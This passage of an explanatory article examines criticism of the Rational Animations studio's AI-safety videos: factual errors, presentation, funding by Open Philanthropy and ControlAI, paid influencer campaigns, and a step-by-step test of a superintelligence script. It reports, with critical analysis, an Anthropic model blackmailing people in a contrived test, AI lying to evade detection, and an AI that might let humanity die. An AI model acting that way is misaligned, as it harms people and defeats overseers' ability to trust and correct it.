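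The first commenter initially called the use of the theorem "dishonest" and then withdrew the word. Writer later agreed with the criticism and called the error "an honest mistake", although the script's main author disagreed with the criticism. Writer said that scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback. In 2021, michaelchen had asked for this kind of checking, but it did not catch an error that specialists noticed quickly. Writer also conceded that another passage was out of date, because the team had written it before the Chinese company DeepSeek became a leading AI developer and had not updated it.

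In a video recommending courses in AI safety, the studio also wrongly said that the organiser, BlueDot Impact, accepted applications at any time. The mistake could have misled viewers who wanted to act, and the studio corrected it in the video.

### Style, cost and output

On the EA Forum, ElectroSwing compared the thumbnails of eight videos and also wanted the channel to have one consistent face or voice. ElectroSwing argued that educational channels often become popular when viewers connect with a likeable presenter, and that YouTube comments on such channels are often about the person as well as the subject. The older videos switched between Writer, who had an accent and a poor microphone, and a cheerful American "radio voice". ElectroSwing suggested remaking or hiding the older videos and testing more thumbnails, preferably without dogs and cats.

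The channel has followed this advice only in part. Miles became its regular narrator, but he had started before ElectroSwing wrote, and guests such as Boeree still voice some characters. The studio also kept its cartoon dogs. ElectroSwing objected to them less than the thumbnail comparison suggests, finding them off-putting in a video about probability but fine in "How to Take Over the Universe (in Three Easy Steps)", where they were subtle and suited the rest of the animation. The grabby aliens viewer had counted the dogs in the video's favour.

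By September 2025 cost had become a complaint even among admirers such as Nick Laing.

Writer had by then criticised the studio's output himself. In *Our new video about goal misgeneralization, plus an apology* (Writer, 2025), he told readers on 14 January 2025 that the studio had fallen short of its plan to make more technical videos about AI safety. Only four of the eight videos it released in 2024 were about AI safety. Two of those were stories, and the other two explained older papers.

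## Criticism that the videos are funded persuasion or oversimplify

In May 2025, four months after that apology, the studio released "What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?", its video with ControlAI. Critics of AI safety videos mostly complain that donors are paying for persuasion presented as education and that the videos oversimplify a disputed forecast. The video is a good test of both complaints because ControlAI, a campaign group, helped write it and the script is public. Most of the critics were discussing other creators, though, and nobody outside the rationalist and EA communities appears to have published a detailed critique of Rational Animations.

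### How ControlAI helped write the video

When Rational Animations posted the video's script to the EA Forum, it said that Arthur Frost, one of its writers, had written the script with Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a report on extinction risk from AI, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds of revision. ControlAI was therefore closer to a co-author than to an ordinary sponsor, which buys a slot in a video someone else wrote.

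People who only watch the video learn less. After the argument, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI", says the video exists because of their support, and adds that the subject has always been important to the studio. He then says "we're running out of time" and tells viewers to visit ControlAI's website to "join the movement". He does not mention that ControlAI's chief executive co-wrote the script, what form the support took, or Open Philanthropy.

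The video also doesn't explain what the movement wants. The script describes stopping or slowing AI development as "another option", without proposing a law. ControlAI is more specific on its current home page, *Superintelligent AI*, where it calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. A viewer could accept all of the video's claims about the danger and still oppose such a ban.

On LessWrong, a member of the team that runs the site called it "a great video" but disliked the ending. The commenter wanted a general overview of what people can do about AI risk, arguing that it would age better and be less likely to betray viewers' trust. Writer agreed that a general ending would have aged better and asked whether the problem was ControlAI in particular.

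The commenter objected partly because they would have avoided promoting almost any single organisation, but they also expected ControlAI to run campaigns with a hidden purpose. For example, the group might stir up anger about deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people made with AI) because a ban would slow AI down, without believing that deepfakes themselves were worth banning. Viewers who had arrived through the video would then have been "taken advantage of", and cooperation on AI risk would become harder. The commenter was predicting ControlAI's conduct, but the studio cannot control what any partner does with the viewers it sends there. However, the smaller channel's success with emails suggests that viewers respond best to one specific request.

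### Whose interests the money serves

The complaint about funding applies even if the studio's writers believe every word of their scripts, because donors can still decide which beliefs reach millions of people by choosing whom to pay. An equally talented studio that thought extinction risk from AI was overblown would probably not have received the same grants. Open Philanthropy placed its 2023 grant under the aim of "growing and empowering the community" that works on catastrophic risks, so it was paying for recruitment as well as teaching.

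Some donors also have money at stake. Two major AI safety donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, according to an April 2026 Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Political groups backed by rival companies say that the regulation AI safety advocates want would favour Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and said that it depended on two stock market listings. If that is right, funding for warnings about AI will increase as AI companies do better.

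This argument fits the ControlAI video badly. The script says that building superintelligence without a way to control it is like gambling with the fate of the species, and the group it promotes wants a ban. A ban would presumably hurt Anthropic's investors. A donor who wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic would do better to fund videos saying that AI is dangerous and that responsible companies should therefore be the ones to build it.

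Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Washington Post that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If so, the bias would show in what videos leave out, and nobody appears to have checked Rational Animations' work for such omissions.

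One outside critic, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, named the channel in *2024*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic". The article said that some of YouTube's "prophecies of AI doom" target children, and listed Rational Animations and Kurzgesagt as "tailored for kids" and funded by Open Philanthropy. It also quoted Rational Animations as saying it had discussed with the funder how videos work better when viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole". The only other mention of the channel was an endnote giving its total funding from Open Philanthropy and noting a further donation planned by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

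Weiss-Blatt offered no evidence about viewers' ages. OutlierKit roughly estimates that 45% of viewers are between 25 and 34, though the cartoon dogs might suggest a younger audience. The "rabbit hole" remark is also less sinister than it sounds, since most educators hope that people will read further, and Writer openly asked LessWrong readers whether to send viewers there. The remark does show that the funder was interested in what viewers do after a video ends.

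In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which does not name the channel, Weiss-Blatt asks journalists to report who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for it. These are fair questions, and the ControlAI video partly answers the last but says little about the other two.

The studio's defenders can reply that all of this is public. Writer announced in 2021 that the channel would spread ideas about rationality and EA, Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and the forum post credits Miotti. But someone who comes across the video on YouTube is unlikely to look up any of these, and the narrator could have said in a few seconds that ControlAI co-wrote the script.

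A donor's motive also doesn't make a claim false, but it can affect how much to trust a claim that is hard to check, and few viewers can check claims about superintelligence.

### Paid videos on both sides

The dispute grew in 2026 as more groups began paying creators. The Washington Post's April article described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their content during those weeks to AI's effects on society. The rule did not specify what they should conclude. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since the previous year and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month.

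According to the article, ControlAI had a paid YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views in 2025 and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million. The article did not name the first video, and no published source identifies it as the one by Rational Animations.

Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously. The sponsorship evidently did not change his mind, and ControlAI paid to reach his viewers with a concern he only partly shares.

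Several critics attacked Green's videos. One YouTube critic said the SciShow episode was wrong to compare AI with the development of atomic power, and that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts from disinformation and corporate accountability. The personal website fromjason.xyz called such rhetoric an "obvious regulatory-capture strategy", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favour. Neither criticism was about Rational Animations.

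Others made the same accusation against the AI companies themselves. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, argued that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restricting smaller rivals. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that frightening stories win the companies publicity and impress investors. Corporate self-interest is a poor explanation of ControlAI's message, since a ban on superintelligence would stop the largest companies from building the product they are competing to make. Those companies may well still benefit from warnings they did not pay for.

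David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, blamed EA donors for public distrust of AI. Citing Weiss-Blatt's research, he claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured it (Fortune, 2025). If he were right, extinction ought to be prominent among the public's worries. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

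In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about an offer she had received. According to a summary in Huxiu's Chinese essay *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), a lobbying group that would not reveal its funder offered her a high fee to say that AI would soon destroy humanity. The script was already written, including which papers to cite and how frightened to look, and she could change little of it. She turned the offer down, and said that creators rarely disclose such deals and that people also pay for optimistic videos about AI.

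*Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, took a milder view. It described the offer as an educational grant of the kind that has long paid for children's television, and considered it a mistake only because Hossenfelder's audience comes for her independent judgement. Neither account mentions Rational Animations. They also differ on what the offer was, since one describes an ordinary grant and the other a finished script from a hidden funder.

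Rational Animations is an educator under the blog's distinction, since most of its videos adapt other people's ideas. But the post did not require strict independence of educators partly because they teach settled material, such as letters and numbers, and extinction risk from AI is far from settled. Still, the studio behaved better than the group Huxiu described, because it named its partner on screen and its own writer worked on the script.

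The AI industry pays creators too. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of the pro-AI political fundraising group Leading the Future. Huxiu put its rate at $5,000 per video. In May 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) highlighted a WIRED investigation that found that the group was behind undisclosed adverts on TikTok and Instagram. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published that November, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Most of their posts did not disclose any payment.

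The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so it has its own reasons to publicise the undisclosed adverts. Still, the adverts are worse than a video that thanks its partner by name. They weaken the idea that only one side is buying influence, but they do not excuse gaps in what Rational Animations tells its viewers.

### Testing the script

The best-documented distortions are in work by people other than Rational Animations. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, criticised a cinema documentary for suggesting that an Anthropic model had learned on its own to blackmail people, when the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts to get that behaviour. Huxiu adds that the widely quoted 96% blackmail rate came from a scenario in which the researchers had blocked every legitimate way out, and that the rate under normal conditions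 was zero. Weiss-Blatt's review does not mention Rational Animations, and the ControlAI script does not use the experiment.

That script simplifies differently. It presents AI's capabilities as a line rising from 2019 and describes what could happen if the line continues, which puts past events and speculation on the same chart. The narration gives no unit for the line, so nobody can say how fast it is rising or how far away superintelligence is.

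| Step in the script | Support it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI improved quickly from 2019 to 2025 | Examples from successive models | Evidence |
| AI will do anything a person can do on a computer | The trend so far | Forecast, now more plausible |
| AI will improve AI, and progress will speed up | AI already helps to develop AI | AI's help is evidence; a runaway is a forecast |
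| AI will surpass all humans combined | Copying, speed and shared improvements | Forecast, with its pace contested |
| Humanity will probably die out | Comparisons with extinct animals and ants; weak control of present AI | Contested |

The script responds to two doubts about general AI. It answers the objection that AI does not really think by noting that chess programs beat world champions regardless of what they understand. That is a good answer, because the script's argument depends only on what AI can do. It answers the objection that progress will hit a wall by noting that people have wrongly predicted one for years. This answer is weaker, because a record of bad forecasts is also a reason to distrust confident forecasts of further progress. The theorem shown on screen adds no real support, as LessWrong readers had pointed out.

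The script's claim that AI would help to build AI has nevertheless come true. In 2025, its answer to whether AI could write a research paper was "not yet, but eventually, and maybe quite soon". By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and was doing a growing share of their research.

It is less certain that this leads to runaway improvement. Training a new model takes chips, electricity and time, and better ideas may become harder to find. The script omits these limits and describes improvement continuing until only the laws of physics stand in the way. It includes the comparison that a phone has a million times the memory of the Apollo computer, yet its memory is still a million times less dense than DNA. This shows that there is plenty of room for improvement, but not how quickly AI would make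 those improvements.

Its case for superintelligence is stronger on some points than others. The script is right that developers can run millions of copies of a model, which work fast and can share what one of them learns. It also notes that AI kept improving after it reached human level at board games, facial recognition and some medical diagnosis. Answers to those tasks are fairly easy to score. Success in politics and business is harder to score and so harder to practise, and The Washington Post reported that sceptical experts think forecasts of doom underestimate the complexity of the real world.

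The most disputed step in the argument is the one to human extinction. The script says humanity would "probably" die out for the same reason as many animals, which disappeared because humans were busy reshaping the world and did not bother to keep them alive. A LessWrong commenter objected that people had actively destroyed species such as the passenger pigeon through selfishness and short-sightedness, and that the most intelligent people tend to care more about nature. Since chatbots learn from human writing, the commenter also expected a much smarter one to keep some human values. The commenter saw a greater danger in a person deliberately setting a powerful AI on others.

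Another reader replied with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The reader's example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who was brilliant and urged a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. On this view, an AI could harm people out of indifference, without hating them.

The thesis shows that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, which answers the claim that intelligence alone would make AI kind. It does not show that present training methods would produce one. To argue that they would, the script relies on the weakness of current safeguards, since users can get round them and researchers see only part of how a model reaches its decisions. Both were still problems in late 2026. But an AI that sometimes breaks its rules is very different from one that would let humanity die, and the script gives little reason to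 expect that the first would lead to the second.

The claim is also hard to test. According to the script, people can catch today's AI when it lies but will lose that ability once AI is more capable than they are. Bad behaviour now would then count as a warning, but good behaviour would be little evidence of safety. A November 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, takes its title from this kind of objection. The fair reply is that the argument's earlier steps were testable, and those tested so far have held up. The last step may be impossible to test safely, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that extinction is likely.

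An ending that depends on several uncertain steps is also less certain than any one of them. If each of the last four steps in the table had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Even a 6% chance would justify a great effort to prevent the outcome. But the script gives no probabilities. It calls the whole sequence "the default path", though it also says the future could go other ways and the outcome is avoidable.

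The script's most misleading omission, and perhaps the simplest to fix, is that it never mentions disagreement among experts. It opens with the Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Washington Post reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The two positions are compatible, since the script does not say the danger is imminent, but a viewer who heard only the script's side would get a false idea of how far experts agree.
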